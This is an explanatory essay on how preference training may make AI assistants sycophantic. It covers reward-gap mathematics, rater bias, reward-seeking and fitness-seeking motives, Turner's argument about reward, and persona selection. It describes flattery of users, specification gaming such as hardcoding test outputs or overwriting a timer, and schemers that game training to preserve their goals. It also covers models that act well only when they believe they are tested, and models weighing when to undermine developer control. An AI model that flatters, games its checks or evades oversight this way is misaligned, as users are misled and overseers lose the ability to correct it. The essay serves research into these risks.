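The 62–38 split on the brain question gave scores of 1.2 and 0.7, so at β = 2 the multipliers are $e^{2.4} = 11.0$ for accepting the myth and $e^{1.4} = 4.06$ for correcting it. If 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, training raises that share by 0.21 × 6.97 / 6.15, or 0.24, to about 54%. If only 2% agree at first, the same raters and training raise the share to about 5%.

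| Optimisation strength | Agreement starting from 2% | Agreement starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3% | 41% |
| β = 2 | 5% | 54% |
| β = 4 | 13% | 76% |
| β = 8 | 53% | 96% |

The difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user's stance, is largely protected. A developer can therefore limit the damage from biased raters by training the model, before reinforcement learning starts, to keep correcting a myth after a user has stated it.

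But this protection has limits. In the table, the confident model's agreement grows by a factor of 2.6 at β = 2, and the undecided model's by 1.8. The confident model's agreement rises by fewer percentage points only because it starts so low. With the same gap between scores, the undecided model reaches 50% agreement at a β of about 1.7 and the confident one at about 7.8.

### Weak optimisation and the reward gap

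When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement simplifies to

$$p' - p \approx \beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the reward gap, meaning the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. The direction of the change then depends only on the sign of Δ. In the brain question the gap is 0.5. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives a rise of 1.05 percentage points from 30%, and the exact formula gives 1.06. It's still not far off at β = 2, where it gives 21 points instead of 24.

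Over a set of prompts, the total change at weak optimisation depends on the average of $p(1-p)\Delta$. Prompts on which the model is undecided therefore count the most. A developer could see agreement with false beliefs fall overall while it rises on many individual prompts, because the gap is positive on some and negative on others. (Shapira and colleagues found a positive gap on roughly 30–40% of their test prompts.)

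### From raters' choices to the gap

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If the scores fit the raters' choices exactly, averaging over every pairing of an agreeing answer $a$ with a correcting answer $c$, weighted by how often the base policy gives each, yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,c}\!\left[\log\frac{P(a \text{ beats } c)}{1 - P(a \text{ beats } c)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_a[r(a)] - \mathbb{E}_c[r(c)] = \Delta$$

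So the average log-odds on mixed pairs is the reward gap. For the brain question, the gap is $\log(62/38)$, or 0.49. Comparisons between two agreeing answers help rank those answers but don't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

The gap also depends on what kind of corrections the base policy writes. Suppose half are blunt and half are tactful, and raters choose the agreeing answer over a blunt correction 80% of the time but over a tactful one only 45%. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.20, and the gap is their average, 0.59. If the base policy wrote only tactful corrections, the gap would be −0.20, and weak optimisation would reduce agreement even though the raters' preferences were the same.

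Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference in the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions they tested. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

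The bias in this argument is towards the user's position, whichever side of a debate that is. A rater could favour an answer supporting a tax cut when the user supports it and one opposing it when the user opposes it. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side could therefore still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

### Why raters might prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters prefer agreement. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or more supportive and saves the user from embarrassment. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that looks correct.

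The main evidence for the first reason comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of comparisons it had not been fitted to, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, so the data favoured both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

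To test the second reason, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that convincingly agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation, using 266 misconceptions. The crowdworkers had no internet access and had not written the prompts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. It also doesn't show whether crowdworkers who chose the sycophantic answer already believed the misconception or were persuaded by the answer.

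Sharma and colleagues ranked the difficulty of each misconception by the probability Claude 2 assigned to it being true. If other models are uncertain about the same claims, raters are least reliable where $p(1-p)$ is likely to be large, which is also where a biased reward has the most effect on the model.

Raters who choose the kinder answer need different instructions, while raters who are mistaken need time and a way to check facts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a separate source of bias, changes in the rater's state during the work, but accepts the same account of how the bias reaches the policy.

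A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from raters who have no bias, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's crowdworker data and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. They point out that a model trained on such data can learn to associate agreement with reward in general, even if raters had good reasons to prefer the agreeable answers. A reward model would then give agreement too much credit when the user is wrong.

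### When the sign reverses

The reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. At higher values of β, the exponential gives far more weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 5. Correcting answers then average 0.05, so the gap is 0.95 in favour of agreement. If 30% of answers agree at first, that share rises to 39% at β = 0.5. But at β = 2, the average multiplier is 7.4 for agreeing answers and 221 for correcting ones, so the share falls to about 1%.

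The reverse case is more worrying. If every correction scores 1, and 1% of agreeing answers are charming enough to score 5 while the other agreeing answers score 0, corrections score 0.95 higher on average. Training at β = 2 would still raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 93%. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect that share to fall.

The gap can also be negative when raters usually prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are warm and plausible, and beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24, because the log-odds for the gushing answers are so far below zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win any share of comparisons short of 100% and still have a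 negative gap.

This second case seems less important for real training than it first looks. With these numbers, agreement falls at β = 0.1 but already rises at β = 0.2, and at β = 1 it goes from 30% to about 45%. The exponential soon gives almost no weight to the answers that raters hate, so the warm, plausible ones dominate.

### Ideal training and real training

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum for every prompt separately. In practice, reward models are trained on a limited number of comparisons, so their scores for other answers are estimates. Policies are networks in which an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations, along with over-optimisation, could alter the predicted effect. Their result for best-of-N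 is exact, since it involves no training.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, even with unlimited data. In one example from the paper, answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time and d to c 94% of the time, yet they prefer c to b 64% of the time. For pairs with one answer of each kind, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

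The paper bounds the effect of a poor fit on the reward gap. If the raters' probabilities and the reward model's all lie between δ and 1 − δ on mixed pairs, and differ by ε on average, the gap is at least the average log-odds minus $\varepsilon/[\delta(1-\delta)]$. For example, if every probability is between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so an average log-odds of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. With an average error of 5 points, the correction is 0.56, so the gap could be positive or negative.

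### What the view predicts

The covariance formula holds for any reward if training reaches the optimum, so tests can't really refute it. The claims that could turn out false are those about raters, reward models and how well real training matches the ideal.

If the view is right, raters should favour agreement on mixed pairs where the user is wrong, at least on the prompts where sycophancy grows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this preference varies greatly with who is judging and how. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. The view therefore predicts that a model trained on Community Alignment would become less sycophantic than one trained on Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee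 and colleagues didn't train models on these comparisons, so the prediction remains untested.

Reward models learn from raters' preferences, so they should also prefer agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. When a model favoured the correct answer and the user then suggested a wrong one, the model switched in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. This supports the view but doesn't establish that the preference came from human raters.

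The policy should then move in the direction of the gap, and further under stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues saw this with best-of-N selection, where agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made the sampled model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, while reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2. The theory allows for both outcomes, so a rise or fall is weak evidence unless someone has measured the gap on the same prompts.

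### What would count against it

The strongest evidence against this view would be a model that becomes more sycophantic after training on comparisons that favour correction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In its preference data, when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Yet after DPO on this data, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%.

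The preferences in this dataset came from AI models, not people. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer, and a much smaller and far less sycophantic model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. Something in the difference between the two models' writing made the trained model sycophantic, even though the answers were hardly ever sycophantic.

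This undermines the step from raters' choices to the reward gap, though it doesn't contradict the covariance formula. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, so the comparisons did almost nothing to determine the scores for the tested situation. The model had to generalise from other material. Shapira and colleagues' assumption of unlimited data rules out such generalisation, so raters' bias towards agreement can't be the only way that preference training produces sycophancy.

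The view would also be weaker if models were just as sycophantic before they learned from any preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared stages of training for three open models on three tests. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The formula explains changes from the base policy, but not why 30% of a base policy's answers might already agree with a false belief. A small rise can still be consistent with a biased reward. One model already sided with users on 92% of opinion questions, so a gap of 0.5 at β = 1 would add only about 3 points. The decreases are harder to explain if raters generally favour agreement. But some of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' preference-trained models, so raters' preferences could have influenced the three models indirectly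 before their own preference training.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues for a rival explanation in which models give too much weight to any position they find in the conversation, and the user's approval plays no special part. When a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models sided with the source more often, in many cases by a large margin. If raters had mainly taught models to please the user, one would expect models to side with the user more often. But raters might also favour answers that defer to apparent authorities, in which case the same mechanism would apply with a different $g$.

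## The view that the assistant learns to seek its grader's approval

Raters' preference for agreement can make a model agreeable even if nothing in the model represents raters. A stronger view is that training can produce a model that predicts what its grader will reward and answers accordingly. Such a model would please users because doing so usually scores well, or because it treats them as stand-ins for the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In this behavioural sense, a model seeks approval if its answers change when its beliefs about the grader change.

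### Why aiming at approval scores higher

Cotra's 2021 essay compares training to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run an inherited company. The candidates include saints, who want to serve the child's long-term interests, sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child now, and schemers, who want the company for their own ends. Any of them can do well in an interview that a child designs. Cotra's example of a sycophant is a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers seem to make a lot of money. It may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the reported returns look excellent.

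Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argues that when raters are wrong about something and the model knows better, an honest answer scores lower than one that matches the raters' belief. Raters also tend to overlook rare disasters, so a model that manages a supply chain could score higher by improving day-to-day efficiency, which people notice, at the expense of protection against occasional severe shortages. Cotra calls raising the score in these ways "playing the training game", and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it "situationally-aware reward hacking".

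Suppose a model answers 100 requests for business advice and earns a point each time the rater approves. On 90 requests, the rater approves the plan that is best for the user. On the other 10, the rater approves only a plan that looks cheaper but exposes the firm to shortages. A model that always gives the best plan earns 90 points, while one that always gives the plan the rater will approve earns 100. With better raters who make only 2 such mistakes, the scores are 98 and 100. The model that always gives the best plan never scores higher, and it ties only if the raters make no mistakes that the other model could exploit. Cotra concludes that better raters reduce the advantage of seeking approval but don't eliminate it.

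But the approval-seeking model has to predict raters accurately. It falls behind the model that serves the user if it misjudges the raters on more than 10 requests, or more than 2 with the better raters. Better raters therefore make the advantage of predicting their approval both smaller and harder to get.

Cotra's 2022 essay assumes a model that understands its own training and its raters' psychology very well. This hypothetical model can automate scientific research, and Cotra's main concern is that it would eventually seize power. Cotra regards flattery and white lies as a mild form of the problem. Cotra thought that GPT-3 had only a superficial grasp of its own situation, but the assumption is less hypothetical now. Højmark and colleagues report that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader wants, without special prompting.

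### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain how such a motive could develop. Their example is a coding agent whose reward adds up the tests its code passes and a reward model's score. Suppose one test is wrong and expects a function to return 5 when the correct answer is 4. Code that returns 5 for that one input gets a higher reward than correct code, so training makes it more likely by strengthening whatever computations in the network favoured it. Those computations then have more effect on what the model does later, including after release.

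Mallen and Shlegeris call such a computation a cognitive pattern. Its influence is how much the model's behaviour depends on it. In principle, one could measure this by removing the pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without it. They define a motive as a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to a particular outcome.

Very different motives can lead to the same code:

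- A reward-seeker returns 5 because passing the test raises its reward.
- A schemer has some long-term aim that it can pursue only if its motives survive training, so it returns 5 to keep training from changing them.
- A kludge, or bundle of narrower motives, returns 5 because one of them is to pass whatever tests are present.

The reward is the same in each case, so the update strengthens whichever motive produced the code. Likewise, if an answer that accepts the myth that we use only 10% of our brains scores well, training can strengthen a habit of accepting premises or a tendency to work out what raters like. A motive to write correct code or to inform the user does worse in these cases because it sometimes leads to a lower-scoring response.

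Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, because the motive an assistant ends up with depends on how likely each motive was to begin with as well as on how well it scores in training. The highest-scoring motive may therefore not be the most likely one. If training favours reward-seeking over honest helpfulness by a factor of 5, but helpfulness was 20 times as likely at the start, helpfulness is still 4 times as likely afterwards. Many current models probably finish training without ever using some of the tricks that would have increased their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

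A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Habits are faster, since the model doesn't have to reason about its grader before answering, but they may fail on an unfamiliar task. If the model can work out what would score well on that task, training will strengthen the more general motive. Mallen and Shlegeris allow that a few habits might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. That could well be true of an assistant that learned how to respond to users from a single reward model, but it seems less likely for one that was also trained on thousands of varied coding and research tasks.

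### Close relatives of reward-seeking

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several goals that training could favour for the same reasons. It uses "fitness-seeker" for any model that aims to be selected by training, or aims for something that leads directly to selection.

Some fitness-seekers would be more short-sighted than others. Many training methods reinforce an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

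$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose each reply in a conversation gets its own score, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Flattery earns an extra point now but loses 1.5 points on the next reply, when the user discovers the mistake. A model that aims at the discounted return on its current reply would flatter, since 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 is positive, but one that aims at the total score for the conversation would not, since flattery lowers that total by half a point. If the conversation gets only one score, at the end, the two models behave identically.

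Another kind of fitness-seeker would aim to stay in use, even at the cost of reward. Redwood Research suggests that an "honest test" could distinguish it from a reward-seeker. Developers might truthfully offer a model a high reward for encouraging a fictional user's delusion, then retrain any model that accepted. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it, while a model that aimed to stay in use would refuse and so look well behaved. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training away the reward-seekers they catch, they may end up with models that aim to stay in use, which are harder to spot.

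The case that seems closest to a chat assistant appears only briefly, in an appendix. Training might produce a model that tries to be helpful but mistakes whatever gets rewarded for what users want. It would usually behave like a reward-seeker, but it might stop flattering a user who convinced it that they didn't want flattery.

### With a user and no grader

Once the assistant is released, normally no grader scores its replies. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker would do then, but there are at least three possibilities.

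The model might treat the user as the rater. This would be reasonable if the developer trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The assistant would then adapt to each user, agreeing with one that a business plan is sound and with another that the same plan is reckless, and offering criticism to users who reward it.

The assistant might instead guess what would have scored well and act as if the conversation were part of training. Redwood Research argues that a model that slackens whenever it believes training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward, so training discourages slackening. That pressure could be weak, however, if nothing in training looks as convincingly real as an actual conversation. A model that acts as if it were still in training would keep catering to its raters' tastes, so if they had rewarded long lists of caveats, users would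 get them too.

The third possibility is that the model stops caring about approval once it believes that nobody is grading. Its other motives would then have more influence. It might correct a user whom it would have flattered in training, or put less effort into work that nobody will check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that if a model has strong evidence that no reward exists, it might reconsider what to pursue, with unpredictable results.

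| What the model does without a grader | User asks for no caveats, but raters rewarded them | Model becomes convinced that nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the user as the rater | Leaves them out | Keeps trying to please the user |
| Guesses what would have scored well | Tends to keep them | Changes little |
| Stops caring about approval | Depends on its other motives | Changes noticeably |

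These signs overlap in practice. Raters see the prompt too, so they may have rewarded answers that followed a request for no caveats. A model that has only habits from training, and no view of its grader, could also behave much like the one that guesses what would have scored well.

### Whether approval could ever be enough

A reward-seeker might be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares the wish for a high score to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it's compatible with being a good person, and people mostly steal food when they have no better way to get it. If a model wants a high score, the developer can provide one with almost no effort. If it wants an actual training update, the developer could calculate one with the top reward and then not use the altered weights.

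Developers would set the payment by offering the model real choices to find a guaranteed amount that it values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. During normal use, they would pay this amount for every task unless they caught the model undermining their control. If getting caught is worth 0 to the model and its favourite outcome is worth 1, cooperation is worth 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers will pay. A model that fully trusted them would cheat only if it thought its chance of success was above 99%. If it thought there was a 50% chance they would pay, it would cheat whenever it thought its chance of success was above about 49.5%.

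Giving every answer a high score can't satisfy the assistant's desire for approval during the training that shapes it, because that training needs some answers to score higher than others. Some versions of the desire would also be hard to satisfy afterwards. Training with relative scores, as in GRPO, might produce a model that wants to beat the alternatives, and giving every answer top marks wouldn't satisfy it. A high score also wouldn't satisfy a model that wants to be the one in use.

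A model might also seek reward for all its copies, or for future conversations. As a rough guess, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) puts 55% on near-future reward-seekers seeking reward only in the current episode and 45% on their having wider aims, which might be harder to satisfy.

Redwood Research acknowledges other risks. A satisfied model may put in less effort, and training it to work harder may make it harder to satisfy. If a model also has a small ambition for power, meeting its more easily satisfied wants could leave that ambition to drive its behaviour. Developers also need to find out what the model wants. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 charitable donation with a $5 bonus for good work, and in the other it declined to choose. These answers reveal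 little, because a model that didn't want reward might answer the same way as one that did but expected disapproval for admitting it.

Guaranteeing an assistant a high score could help show why it flatters users, even if it didn't solve the problem. If the assistant believes the guarantee, it should flatter less if it was doing so to get the score, but about as much as before if flattery is a habit. Redwood Research expects training to have hardwired some of a model's reward-chasing behaviour, so the guarantee would probably reduce sycophancy only partly. Nobody has yet reported trying this with sycophancy.

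### Equal scores don't reveal a motive

The main objection is that this argument shows only that reward-seeking would score well. Cotra's 2021 essay illustrates this with an invented object, a "thneeb". If every example of a thneeb is red and has the same shape, a network that recognises the colour and one that recognises the shape both get full marks. People expect shape to matter, but neural networks usually learn to recognise colour. *Physics of RL* (2026) makes the same point about motives with a simple mathematical model of training, in which a policy can in principle reach perfect performance with or without reasoning about reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that reward normally strengthens habits without becoming a goal.

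Mallen and Shlegeris accept that scores alone can't settle which motive an assistant learns, which is why their model includes starting probabilities. But they argue that scores are still evidence, and that when the reward is flawed, this evidence counts against the motive developers hope for. They also argue that the motive matters even if it makes no difference in training, because it affects what an assistant does in new situations. For example, an assistant that cares about users and one that cares about its grader may give identical answers until a user asks about something that no rater could have checked.

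This is a good reply to anyone who infers from high ratings that an assistant has its users' interests at heart. It's a much weaker reason to think the assistant seeks reward rather than follows a bundle of habits, since both can get full reward and the arguments about simplicity and speed conflict. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay argued that arguments from the number of possible motives have no force without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. Ordinary sycophantic answers aren't that evidence, because all of these motives predict them. A better test is to teach one copy of a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want the opposite, teach a second copy the reverse, and compare their answers, as Højmark and colleagues did with versions of OpenAI's o3.

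## The view that reward leaves habits and a character, not a goal

Training could also make an assistant attentive to users without giving it any goal involving reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever produced a good answer, and the assistant keeps giving that kind of answer whether or not anyone scores it. Turner (2022) argues for this view of reinforcement learning in general in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds that in a chat assistant, training may strengthen a whole character that the network first learned from human writing.

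### What reward does to a network

In the simplest policy-gradient method, an answer $y$ changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

$$\bigl(r(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $b$ is the expected score for the prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The score determines only how far the weights move and whether they move forwards or backwards. The network never receives the score as input.

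Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word suggests something that a learner enjoys and wants.

### Turner's argument

A "reward optimizer", in Turner's sense, reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A chat assistant of this kind would rather have top marks recorded for an answer it never gave than give a user an excellent answer that nobody scores. The argument that training is unlikely to produce one has roughly four steps:

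1. Reward affects a model only by changing it, which makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. These changes mostly build on computations that the model already uses when it acts.
3. Those computations mostly concern the task, such as where the rubbish is or what the user asked.
4. A model whose decisions have never depended on reward therefore has no reason to start pursuing it on discovering that it exists.

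Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens routines such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does and could press it. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive. One might object that the robot could have started out with the thought "if binning rubbish leads to reward, bin the rubbish", which training would then strengthen. Turner replies that in a blue room it could equally have started out with a thought about making the wall blue, so we would still need to explain why it had the thought about reward.

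The second step is the least secure. The essay first said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner corrected this, since it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and relied instead on the weaker claim in step 1. The second step is now only an expectation that networks learn most easily by building on what they already do, just as someone who runs away from wolves can quickly learn to run away from bears.

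Training selects for high reward, but it doesn't have to produce models that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it, which for an assistant may include a warm tone and acceptance of the user's premise. But training doesn't have to produce habits either, and we can't use a model's score to tell habits from reward-seeking, since both can earn the same score.

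Some algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of each state back to its neighbours until the estimates settle. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the resulting policy would be to travel there and take it. Turner argues that such guarantees depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action. A trained model can therefore miss high-scoring behaviour indefinitely. And if the assistant doesn't aim to maximise its score, a score below the maximum doesn't leave it unsatisfied.

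### Gaming a task and wanting the score

By 2025, coding models often cheated on tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into their code, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, as these coding models did. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns the maximum. Turner classes almost all observed cases as specification gaming, which the original essay never ruled out and which can also include ordinary sycophancy.

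A model's written reasoning may not show whether it wants reward. If it includes "to get higher reward, I should do X", that could be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of text about AI systems, a step towards some other goal, or a real desire for reward.

The line between the two behaviours can also be hard to draw. One reader described a model that was told to minimise the time taken to compute a function and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering with the measurement, but a habit of making reported numbers look good could have the same result, because the measured time was also what the instructions asked the model to reduce. Another suggestion in the discussion was that models would learn to maximise reward if it came as a real-valued score instead of a pass or fail. This is speculation, but it would concern chat assistants more than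 coding agents, because reward models give scores on an open-ended scale.

Turner withdrew the argument that reward could become a model's main goal only if the model sought it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know that reward exists. That may be true of the robot, or of a child who comes to value friends long before hearing about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward and reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can already be reasoning about reward when it produces a high-scoring answer, and training can strengthen that reasoning like any other. Steps 3 and 4 may therefore fail for language models trained with RLHF.

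Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. Models have learned the concept of reward and may also have absorbed a stereotype that clever AI systems pursue it. Developers could probably instil that goal if they tried. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

In 2022 the argument gave a reason to think reward-seeking was improbable in language models. Since the withdrawal, it mainly shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable. A reader who had ranked the essay among the best of its year came to a similar position, that forms of reward-seeking are "very likely" but don't follow by definition.

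### Algorithms that do pursue reward

Critics also object that the argument fits only some kinds of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Turner added a note saying the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves for the ones with the best predicted result, so it's fair to say it optimises reward. Best-of-N selection also searches for the highest score, though the selection program does this rather than the language model.

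Some critics think the claim fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can train a network that itself pursues reward. Their example is a choice between two levers whose payoffs sometimes swap. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until further training slowly reverses the habit. A network that receives its past choices and rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and it then does so without any change to its weights.

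Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and past results make it 99% likely that the left lever is still the good one. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. Three failures in a row raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 64:99, and a fourth raises them to 256:99, so switching is then the better choice. The trained network keeps track of where the reward is, even though nothing in the training method plans ahead.

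This example is consistent with Turner's essay. Turner accepts that reward can become a target, and asks for a specific account of how training would cause that. In this case, the network received its rewards as input and the levers kept swapping, so it got more reward by keeping track of it. Chat assistants don't normally see their scores, but they do see users' reactions. A model trained on long conversations could learn to treat thanks or irritation as the lever network treats reward. To an observer, this habit would look very much like a desire for approval.

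### Training as the choice of a character

If reward mostly strengthens what is already in the network, the result depends on what pretraining put there. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a pretrained network can simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. In their account, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so the user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates.

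On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like someone who would give it. Suppose the network starts with a 60% probability that the Assistant is an honest expert, 20% that it is a flatterer and 20% that it is a kind person who believes the myth about brains. The expert would accept the myth 5% of the time and the other two 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, rewarding one answer that accepts the myth lowers the expert's probability to about 9% and raises the others to about 46% each. (The numbers are invented, and real training moves in much smaller steps.) If training then rewards lavish praise for a weak poem, the flatterer becomes more likely than the believer, because believing the myth doesn't explain the praise. The assistant would then start flattering users on subjects that never came up in training.

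Some experiments suggest that training changes behavior far beyond the situations it covered, which we would not expect if it left only a set of separate habits. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code in response to simple requests and then expressed a desire to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They compare that case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of this.

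The persona selection model might also explain why OLMo 3 became more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' experiment, even though hardly any of the preferred answers were sycophantic. Training may have selected the kind of character that wrote those answers, including its tendency to flatter, but other features of the writing could also explain the result.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. Although it was writing the user's words, the model continued the message with the outcome for the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained network showed no such preference. Later training had evidently changed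 how the model writes the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

They also describe how a network could pursue approval without any of its characters wanting it. If a developer trained for user engagement, the network might learn to switch between personas until one held the user's attention. They consider it plausible that much more training after pretraining will make personas a poorer guide to behaviour. They didn't notice this during 2025, although such training grew substantially that year.

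### Tracking and changing sycophancy inside a network

As a network processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for a trait, researchers average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and flattering answers averaged (3, 1) while plain ones averaged (1, 1). The direction $w$ would be (2, 0). Multiplying a new answer's numbers by the matching numbers in $w$ and adding the results gives its flattery score, which is 5 for an answer at (2.5, 4) and 2 for one at (1, 4). Researchers can use this score to track flattery as the model writes. They can also change the model's behavior by replacing the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where a positive $\alpha$ adds flattery and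 a negative one removes it.

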